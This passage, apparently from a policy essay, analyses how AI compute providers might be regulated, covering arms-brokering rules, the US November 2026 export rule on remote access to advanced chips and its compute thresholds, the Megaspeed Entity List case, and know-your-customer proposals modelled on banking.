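Arms lists mostly describe things that an official can identify. The UK's category B, for example, includes missiles with a range of over 300 kilometres. Nobody can apply a description like that to a model that doesn't exist yet. Even the developer may not know what the model can do until training ends, and someone else can later change its abilities by fine-tuning it. A threshold such as 10²⁵ operations is easier to check, but it measures the size of the training run and does not cover the customer in Case 1.

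Governments have tried to control exports of general-purpose software before. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, when President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of goods with civilian uses after years of objections from software companies and researchers. The Commerce Department also added the weights of some advanced AI models to its list in January 2025, but later removed them.

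AI chips are on the Commerce Department's list too, not the arms list. Under Part 129, helping someone to manufacture such items in the United States or export them isn't brokering. The current US brokering rules therefore don't cover ordinary compute, however broadly a court reads "on behalf of another". They might apply if a customer used the chips to train software for a listed weapon, such as a missile's guidance system. An unsure provider could ask the State Department in writing whether it was brokering, using the procedure in the eCFR's *§ 129.9 Guidance*. But it would have to describe the item and everyone's activities fully, which is difficult when it can't open the customer's files.

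The licence application raises the same problem. An arms broker can name the missile, the quantity and the buyer, while a GPU cloud can give the customer's name and the number of chip-hours but would have to rely on the customer to say what the model is for. An approval under Part 129 can last up to four years, so a provider could perhaps apply once for a long-term customer instead of once for each job. That wouldn't work for strangers who expect to rent a machine within two minutes. Registration would be affordable, since the State Department's 2013 figures imply a fee of about $2,250 per broker, but requiring a separate licence for every $600 rental would probably end the business.

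Detailed proposals to license compute providers as arms brokers seem to be rare, if any exist. Heim and colleagues compared them to airlines and banks instead, perhaps because banks mainly check the customer, whom a compute provider can usually identify. An arms licence also depends on the item, which the provider usually can't see.

A law can also restrict help according to its purpose, without listing specific items. Article 19 of the UK's Export Control Order bans unlicensed technical assistance to people abroad for anything the provider knows is intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles to carry them. "Technical assistance" includes "any other technical service", which might cover renting out computing power, although a court could decide that the phrase covers only more active help.

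The ban also applies once the government has told the helper that the work may have such a purpose. This second trigger suits compute well because a provider can't see what its customer is training, but an intelligence agency may have other evidence and could warn the provider. The provider would then have to stop or get a licence, but wouldn't have to assess the model. However, the government would first have to discover the customer, and then warn the provider before the customer downloaded the weights, which in Case 1 would mean within a day.

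### Are chips more like factory equipment?

Arms lists sometimes include the machines that make weapons. The UK's category B covers production equipment "specially designed" for shoulder-fired missiles, so someone who arranges the sale of such equipment between two foreign countries needs a licence, just as they would for the missiles themselves. Production equipment is more like compute than a finished weapon is, because both are used to make something else.

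The words "specially designed" limit the comparison, though. An ordinary lathe isn't in category B merely because a missile factory could use it, and an AI chip is more like that lathe. Even a cluster built for one developer is usually designed for training models in general, not harmful ones. Microsoft makes a similar argument about OpenAI's supercomputer in the authors' copyright lawsuit.

The provider also keeps its equipment, so a better comparison might be a machine shop that rents out its lathes by the hour. Customers bring their own designs, lock the door while they work and take the parts home. If a customer makes a gun, most people would want to know what the owner had noticed and whether the owner had asked any questions. The UK's rules on production equipment don't address this, because they apply when someone supplies the equipment from one foreign country to another, and rented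 chips don't move.

A trained model is software, and the UK's trade controls exclude software even when it is on the military list. Someone in London could therefore arrange the sale of a military AI model between two foreign companies without a trade control licence, unless sanctions or another law applied. The EU definition of brokering covers such a sale, because the EU's military list includes software. A country that wanted to regulate compute providers as brokers should probably close this gap first. Otherwise, it could punish the company that rented out the chips but not the person who arranged the sale of the military model.

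### Agents and resellers are closer to brokers

Some businesses in the compute market resemble arms brokers. For example, a company in an embargoed country might want 2,000 H100s for 90 days. An agent in London could find a data centre in Malaysia with spare chips and negotiate the contract for a 3 per cent commission. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $11.8 million and the agent would earn about $355,000.

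The agent owns no chips and may never visit Malaysia. It brings two parties together and earns money if they agree, which is almost exactly what the UN experts described. The only missing element is a controlled item. A legislature could make computing power one without judging any model, for instance by requiring a licence to arrange large amounts of it for customers from embargoed countries. The agent is well placed to comply, because it must know who the customer is and roughly what the customer needs to find a suitable data centre.

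A reseller buys capacity in bulk and rents it out in its own name, which makes it more like the dealer with a foreign warehouse. The data centre may know only the reseller, not the customers using the chips. Giezendanner and colleagues describe arms brokers who use front companies to hide who is behind a deal. A reseller can hide the real user unintentionally, by treating its customer list as a trade secret. If a rule applied only to the data centre's owner, the owner would check the reseller rather than the people using the chips. Yearly reports from resellers, similar to those required by Part 129, would link the users to the chips.

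Online marketplaces for chips are harder to classify. The UK exempts people who only provide general advertising for category B and C goods, and a website that lists different providers' prices does little more than that. A website that picks the machine, handles the payment and takes a commission is arranging the deal, even if the process is fully automated.

An agent needs only a laptop and a list of contacts, so if the UK applied its rules only at home, the London agent could move to a country without any and carry on. Giezendanner and colleagues describe arms brokers who exploit such differences between countries' rules. They report that some experts doubt whether a country can enforce its brokering rules abroad, and that some countries' constitutions don't allow them to try. Earlier UN research concluded that brokering controls must apply at least partly abroad to work.

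The Malaysian data centre, with its 2,000 chips and power supply, is much harder to move. The authorities could use rules for agents to find out who is really using it, but a customer that has a good lawyer and knows which data centre it wants doesn't need an agent. To stop the rental, a government would still need to impose a duty on whoever controls the chips.

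## What do export controls already require of compute providers?

The United States now puts a duty of this kind on whoever controls the chips. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad has generally needed a US licence to let a Chinese company use more than about 760 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent. The duty comes from export control law, which countries normally use to regulate goods that cross a border. It took the US government years to bring rented chips, which don't cross a border, under that law.

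### How the US system works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Exporters check their item and its destination against the bureau's published list to find out whether they need a licence. Advanced AI chips have been on the list since October 2022.

The rules cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which an item gets a new user or use within the same foreign country. They also cover many goods that have never been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the chips count as products of American technology, so a Japanese company may need the US government's permission to pass them on.

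Some export controls, called end-use controls, depend on what the recipient will do with the item. Under them, a shipment to a friendly country can need a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. Knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when someone ignores facts or deliberately avoids learning them. For example, a Singapore company founded three months ago, with no website and investors in Shenzhen, might ask to rent 2,000 chips. If the provider agrees without asking any questions, it can't safely claim later that it didn't know who was behind the company.

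This is much stricter than copyright law after *Cox*, where knowledge alone doesn't make a provider liable. The penalties are also heavier, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation.

### Why rented chips escaped for so long

In January 2009, the Bureau advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau also saw no export when a foreign user ran software on an American server but couldn't download it.

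That made sense when the main worry was that a foreign army might take a computer apart or copy its software, but it makes less sense for AI training, where the customer wants the results of the calculation and doesn't care where the chip is. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on a US trade blacklist, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

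The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the bureau's 2022 limits on chip exports. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips were going to an office in another country. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a data centre in Singapore.

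When the Bureau asked for comments on this gap, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan replied for GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance. They saw an advantage in renting out computing power over exporting chips, because a provider can cut off a customer but nobody can remotely switch off a chip that is already in Shanghai. They favoured controls on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, rather than a ban on all cloud access. The rule that the United States eventually adopted also applies above a threshold, though a fairly low one.

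### Partial measures, from January 2025 to May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared five days before President Biden left office. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and added the weights of some advanced models to the control list. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. The first would have been exempt, the second could normally have expected approval, and the third, which included China, could have expected refusal. The rule was also meant to limit China's use of data centres in other countries.

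Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule.

At the same time, the Bureau published a policy statement about training. It warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also applied to cloud companies that already had the chips and changed how they used them. So some compute providers had a duty from May 2025, but it depended on the purpose of the customer's model, which a provider usually can't see.

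Until January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) normally refused licences to sell advanced chips to China. It then agreed to consider applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing by an independent US laboratory, proof that there are enough chips for American buyers, and safeguards on customer identity and remote access. A Chinese buyer that wants to rent out its H200s therefore has to know who will be using them.

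On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance on the 2023 headquarters rule, which remained in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that some exporters might have thought the rule had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance covered supplying chips to Chinese companies, but not renting computing power to them.

### Who needs the licence now?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap. It added section 744.24 to the export regulations. This section requires a licence for advanced chips when someone knows that a data centre will use them to give "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

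The rule still regulates chips and not computing as such. The person who needs a licence is whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, and that person changes with the situation:

| Situation | Who needs a licence? |
|---|---|
| A distributor sells chips to a Japanese data centre, knowing that it will rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company | The distributor |
| The data centre already has the chips and later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company | The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer |
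| The data centre was already doing this before 19 November 2026 | The data centre, within 90 days |
| A distributor sells chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia that has no Chinese customers | The distributor, because of the destination |
| An American company sends chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, which has no Chinese customers | Nobody, if the exporter files the required reports |

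The second row has the largest effect on compute providers. A data centre may have bought its chips honestly, with no intention of serving Chinese customers, and signed up its first Chinese customer two years later. Under the rule, the new rental changes the chips' use, so it counts as a transfer even though the chips stay where they are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to a provider that took no part in the original export.

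Providers have to check who ultimately owns a customer. A Singapore start-up counts as Chinese if it belongs to a Cayman Islands company owned by a group in Beijing. The rule also covers indirect access and computing that someone else does "for" a Chinese company, so a data centre that rents 2,000 chips to a reseller needs to ask who the reseller's customers are. A start-up that really moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent may fall outside the rule, however many of its engineers stay in Beijing.

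The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it, not 90 days later as some press reports, including the Inquisitr article cited earlier, said. The 90-day period is only for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies, which have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence or else "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a provider that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it wants.

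The last two rows of the table come from a separate part of the rule. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because the Bureau thinks the risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the approved user) is too high there. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. That gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a local competitor in Malaysia, although both would need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from there.

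The rule doesn't seem to cover chips that have never left the United States, since nobody has exported or transferred them abroad. Wiley's alert says the Bureau has narrowed its 2009 position without entirely reversing it. An American cloud provider could still refuse a Chinese company, or a different control could apply, but section 744.24 alone wouldn't stop the company from renting chips in Virginia.

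### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. For one chip:

TPP = rated trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same and the provider doesn't need to know which format the customer uses. The H200 has the same rated speed, and the Bureau's January 2026 rule accordingly gives it as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP.

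The aggregate is simply the sum over all the chips, as the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile explains for licence applications. The threshold therefore works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Renting them would cost about $4.5 million at October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour. A training run of this size is far beyond the customer in Case 1, whose eight chips reach about 1 per cent of the threshold, but it is small for a leading developer. Meta reported using 16 times as many operations to train Llama 3 405B.

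A customer just below the threshold could still train a useful model. DeepSeek-V3, which made its Chinese developer famous at the start of 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimation method. The customer could do that much training in a little over four months, and better training methods would presumably let it get more from the same chips today.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, but not how much it uses in total. A customer with 750 H100s could use them for a year and perform more than 9 × 10²⁴ operations without anyone needing a licence. Heim and colleagues recommended monitoring the rate of use, which a capacity rule does, but a customer can also split its capacity among providers. If it rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers, it has 7,000 chips, and no single data centre exceeds the threshold.

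The rule deals with part of this problem by adding together "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they operate as a unified whole. A provider with 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Singapore could exceed the threshold if it ran them as one system for a Chinese customer. Data centres run by ten rival companies wouldn't normally count as linked. A customer would find it hard to train one large model across them, but could easily run ten smaller jobs.

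It is also unclear whether chips used by unrelated Chinese customers are counted together. If two such customers each use 400 H100s in the same building, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. The Bureau's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". The firm advises its clients to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest, and to send the Bureau comments on how the threshold works by the 19 January 2027 deadline.

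The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let exporters send each recipient chips totaling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold. But the exception wasn't available to Chinese companies, and it counted chips shipped in a year, whereas the new rule counts chips in use.

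### What happens to INF Tech and Tencent?

Both companies in Case 3 are well over the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are each more than twice as fast as an H100 and together have more than 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Tencent's deal in Japan covers 15,000 chips, which together have roughly 40 times the threshold.

If the Indonesian data centre was still serving INF Tech on 19 November, it has to get a licence by February. INF Tech's financial and scientific purposes don't exempt the data centre, but they might help the provider's application, which the Bureau will judge case by case. New chips for the same data centre also need a licence because they are going to Indonesia, unless the company that receives them is American.

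Tencent's position is less certain, because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems". These are models that choose which products an online shop displays or which posts a social network puts first. Tencent runs WeChat, one of the world's largest social networks, and could plausibly use thousands of chips for recommendations alone. It also develops language models, which aren't exempt.

The Japanese provider can't easily tell the difference. Even if power readings reveal training, they wouldn't show whether the model recommends videos or writes computer code. The provider could ask Tencent to certify its use and compare the answer with Tencent's public announcements. After that, it would largely have to trust Tencent, although ignoring obvious signs would still count as "knowledge".

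Apart from the recommender exemption, the rule mostly requires providers to know things they can find out, such as where a customer is headquartered, who owns it and how many chips it rents. These facts are easier to establish than the contents of an encrypted job, and the Bureau expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on all of them. The recommender exemption is the only part of the rule where a licence depends on the job itself, and I expect it to cause the most disputes about what a provider knew.

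If the Bureau refuses a licence, the provider may have to break one of the long contracts that Tan described. A contract under Japanese law may or may not excuse a provider that stops because of an American rule. A provider with no presence in the United States might also ignore the rule, since American officials can't easily prosecute it, but they can stop it buying chips. They have also threatened import restrictions, tighter licensing and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Lichtman and Posner imagined a group of large countries applying this kind of pressure, but here the United States is acting alone and controls the supply of chips.

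### Megaspeed

The government can also act against a particular provider. The Entity List names foreign companies that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence from the Bureau. In November 2026 the Bureau added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that had been a customer of Nvidia.

The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025, American officials inspected the company in Singapore with local police. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations.

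Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and takes the law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count could show whether any chips are missing, but the firm would also need to examine customer records to find out who had been using the rest.

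The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, several of which share Megaspeed's name. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the government listed them because of a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. The government doesn't say that any diversion took place. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decided this in committee, without a trial, and will normally refuse applications to supply the companies.

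No American company can now sell technology to Megaspeed without a licence (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*), which is close to a ban on growth for a business that depends on Nvidia. In a negligence case, the victim would have to prove harm and causation, but Megaspeed has lost its main supplier because of what it might do. The justification is the same as for arms licences, that governments can't recover the goods afterwards, but the company suffers if the government is mistaken.

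The Megaspeed affair is separate from the argument about remote access, though the two are sometimes confused. Before November 2026, moving the chips to China clearly needed a licence, but it was less clear whether renting them in Malaysia to a Chinese company did. The public documents don't establish that Megaspeed moved chips to China.

### Does Congress need to act as well?

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. It would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, backed by Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security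 Act*. The bill becomes law only if the Senate passes it and the president signs it.

The November rule doesn't depend on the bill, because it treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer. But the bill would give the Bureau power over access itself, even without an export or a transfer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill is meant to bring some foreign access to chips inside the United States under export controls, which would cover the Chinese company renting in Virginia. The bill would also make a legal challenge to the Bureau's authority less likely to succeed.

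Providers that rented to Chinese companies before November could bring such a challenge. Morrison Foerster says that the Bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the new rule about whether those earlier rentals were lawful. The providers would reply that the Bureau told the industry in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power was outside the regulations. I think they have the stronger argument for ordinary commercial rentals. Their argument is weaker for any rentals that fell under the May 2025 warning about military uses.

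Providers also worry about the cost. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises cloud companies to expect more checks on foreign customers and to keep records of each transaction. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the bill would make it harder for rival countries to develop military technology, but argues that it would probably hold back US innovation too. A provider that loses a large Chinese customer has less money to spend on new chips, and the customer has more reason to buy from Huawei.

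The Institute for Security and Technology, which wants tighter controls, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round the limits on chips. It also criticised the January 2026 policy on H200s for giving China more advanced chips and being hard to enforce. The November rule is open to a similar objection. A Chinese company that wants Blackwell chips delivered to Shanghai can still expect a refusal, since they are too powerful for the January policy. If it asks a provider in Japan to rent it the same chips, the Bureau will consider the provider's application case by case. A government that thought remote access was as dangerous as possession would presumably refuse both, although GovAI's point about cutting off customers is a reason to treat them differently.

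Who wrote the rule has also caused concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Bureau's staff will have to interpret provisions they didn't write on the threshold, linked data centres and the recommender exemption.

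### The control on model weights has gone

The AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. An exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. The November 2026 rule formally removed the entry.

The rule wouldn't have restricted open-weight releases in any case, because it covered only closed models. A developer might have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a data centre in India, but could have published them worldwide without one. The Bureau was trying to stop rivals from obtaining secrets, and published weights aren't secret. A rule meant to stop strangers from removing a model's safeguards would have restricted published weights rather than closed ones.

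Section 744.24 doesn't distinguish between open and closed models either. A provider needs a licence to let a hospital group in Shanghai use 800 H100s in Japan to train a model that reads scans, even if the group never releases the model. No licence is needed if a company in Toronto wants 30,000 H100s to train a model that it will publish without safeguards. The section doesn't affect the partnership between Amazon and Anthropic in Case 2, because Anthropic is American. It affects a university grant in Case 4 only if the committee gives a large amount of computing on chips abroad to a team from an embargoed country.

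## Would know-your-customer rules work for compute?

The November export rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers and where those customers are based. Banks have asked similar questions for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the US government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Researchers have worked on the idea since 2023, and the US government once drafted a rule but did not finalise it.

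### How the banking rules work

When a company opens an account, a US bank has to:

1. identify the company, by collecting its name, address and tax number and checking them against documents or databases
2. find the beneficial owners, meaning the people who own at least 25 per cent of the company or control it
3. rate the risk that the company will launder money, and look harder at risky customers
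4. monitor the account for payments that don't fit the customer's business
5. report suspicious activity to the Treasury, usually within 30 days, without telling the customer
6. keep the records, generally for five years.

Owners can hide behind other companies, so the bank multiplies the shares along the chain. If a woman owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of the customer, her share is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent, which is above the limit, so the bank records her name. Five people with 20 per cent each would all be below the limit, which is one reason the bank must also record the name of somebody who runs the company.

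Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a bank is liable for its own failures to check, monitor and report, rather than for every crime its customers commit. US law also protects it from being sued by customers it reports in good faith. A compute provider that is liable for its customers' harms has a reason to refuse anyone who looks risky, as in the earlier example of a provider that turned down a $100 profit to avoid $740 of expected liability. Under KYC rules, it can check the same customer, record what it found and take the job.

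A bank that fails to check its customers and report suspicious ones can face large penalties. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For six years its automated systems did not monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. A bank that had checked the same customers and reported them promptly might have handled some of that money without committing an offence.

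### What the banking rules cost and achieve

US banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites the usual estimate of compliance costs, $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022, but that figure comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, looked at 11 banks in 2020 and found lower costs. Compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest.

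In the same review, more than 72 per cent of the staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used the reports in their investigations. But Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that the authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further and confiscated barely 1 per cent of criminal proceeds.

Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the whole system reduces criminal finances by less than 0.1 per cent and costs over a hundred times what it recovers. The estimate mostly covers seized money, so it misses crimes that people never attempted because a bank would have asked questions, and nobody has a good measure of those. The evidence suggests that KYC rules are fairly good at helping investigators decide where to look but poor at stopping money on its way through.

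Penalties matter more than the text of the law. Egan and Heim describe how regulators barely enforced the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and banks mostly ignored them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their deposits into smaller ones. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986.

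### Checks on the largest customers

Egan and Heim would apply these rules only to customers that use enough computing to train a frontier model. They suggest starting at about the training compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and letting the government move the threshold as training methods improve. The provider would calculate each customer's use from its bills and set itself alerts at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut it off.

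The checks would resemble a bank's. A customer would supply proof of incorporation, name its directors and beneficial owners, and describe in general terms what it wanted the chips for. The provider would check these details against official registers, watch for changes in use and keep records. It would also report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear sources of money, and a request for far more computing than today's best models need.

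Some of those signs would flag many innocent customers. One is a director or senior manager with a current affiliation to a research institution in a country of concern, which could flag a British start-up whose chief scientist also teaches in Beijing. Egan and Heim would have the provider report such a customer, but not necessarily refuse it. The provider may still find it simpler to refuse, just as some banks have stopped serving whole countries.

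Billing records also include the experiments a developer runs before its final training run. Egan and Heim note that these can bring its total use to two to four times what the final run needs. A customer that reaches 10²⁵ operations may therefore have trained nothing larger than 2.5 × 10²⁴. This makes the threshold stricter than it looks, though the result is that a provider questions a customer too early rather than too late.

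Heim and colleagues went further the following year and gave providers four jobs:

| Job | What the provider does | Nearest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' model weights and data from thieves | Guarding the vault |
| Record keeper | Stores who used which chips and for how long, and hands this over when the law requires | Keeping account records |
| Verifier | Compares what customers say with what the hardware shows | Checking identities and querying odd payments |
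| Enforcer | Slows, pauses or refuses service to a customer that breaks the rules | Freezing an account |

Security is the least controversial role for compute providers, since customers want it too. Heim and colleagues think that the better providers can already keep out opportunistic hackers but not state-backed ones, and that regulators could set a higher standard for anyone hosting frontier models. A provider acting as a record keeper takes no action until an investigator asks who trained a model after an incident.

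A provider acting as a verifier has to actively check on its customers. Heim and colleagues compare this to selective tax auditing. A spot check or a credible tip leads the provider to ask the customer for an explanation. They treat enforcement as a separate role because it doesn't always depend on the result of verification. An intelligence agency might ask a provider to stop a customer that had passed every check, and a customer that failed one might only need to file a missing form.

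Compute providers can enforce little unless there are rules that their customers must follow. A provider could refuse chips to an unlicensed developer, but the United States doesn't license AI developers. Heim and colleagues say that the government would need new legal powers, formal rules on who may use computing at what scale, and a procedure for appeals. They would also regulate the providers, with spot checks, a register of advanced chips and perhaps licences. Without this oversight, the government would be relying on the word of companies that earn more when they accept a customer.

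### The rule that Commerce never finished

The US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. The rule has three parts, according to the law firm Blank Rome. US providers of infrastructure as a service, and their foreign resellers, would have to identify their foreign customers. They would also have to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could restrict access by particular foreigners or whole countries.

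The rule combined two presidential orders with different aims, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden added the reports on AI training in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That order also required companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

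Both parts of the proposed rule were aimed at foreign customers because they rested on a 1977 law that lets the president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. An American company could have trained the same model on the same chips without its cloud provider reporting anything, although Biden's order required the company itself to report the run. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check domestic customers too, but they thought Congress would probably have to pass a new law to require it.

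The identity checks, however, had no minimum size. According to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, they would have covered a foreign student renting one server, and the definition of infrastructure was broad enough to include proxy services and the systems that look up internet addresses. A provider also can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for information. A presidential advisory committee had criticised the idea in 2023 as ineffective against hackers and bad for privacy and American competitiveness.

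Providers objected to the AI reporting requirement because they would have had to judge work they couldn't see. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that a provider would have had to report when it had "knowledge", in the broad sense used in export law, of a transaction that "could result" in a model covered by the rule. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on what customers certified about their models. This would cost little. It wouldn't catch customers who were willing to lie, but it would make their lies easier to prove later.

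AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as not enacted, and no final version seems to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The department could probably still finalize the identity-check requirements, because they rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which he left in place.

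### California, Europe and Microsoft's new proposal

California nearly enacted know-your-customer rules for compute in 2024. SB 1047, a bill mainly about AI developers, included a section on operators of computing clusters, which it defined as fast-networked machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The section applied when a customer wanted to use enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. Before allowing this, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and ask whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

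This section was close to what Heim and colleagues wanted. It covered both American and foreign customers, exempted small customers, and relied on providers to keep records and enforce the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which puts duties on frontier developers but none on the companies that rent them chips. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also puts its duties on developers.

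The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean whoever develops a model or system. That developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, and must document how much computing it used. The Act doesn't require the company that owned the chips to confirm any of this. The closest clause requires suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes" for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing to give the developer the information and help it needs. A cloud company might fall under this clause, but it would have to help its customer comply, not verify that the customer had done so. A separate EU directive from 2022 requires cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents, whatever their customers run.

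The November export rule seems to be the only recent US or EU law that requires compute providers to check customers because of AI. Under that rule, a provider can stop checking once it is sure that the customer isn't from an embargoed country.

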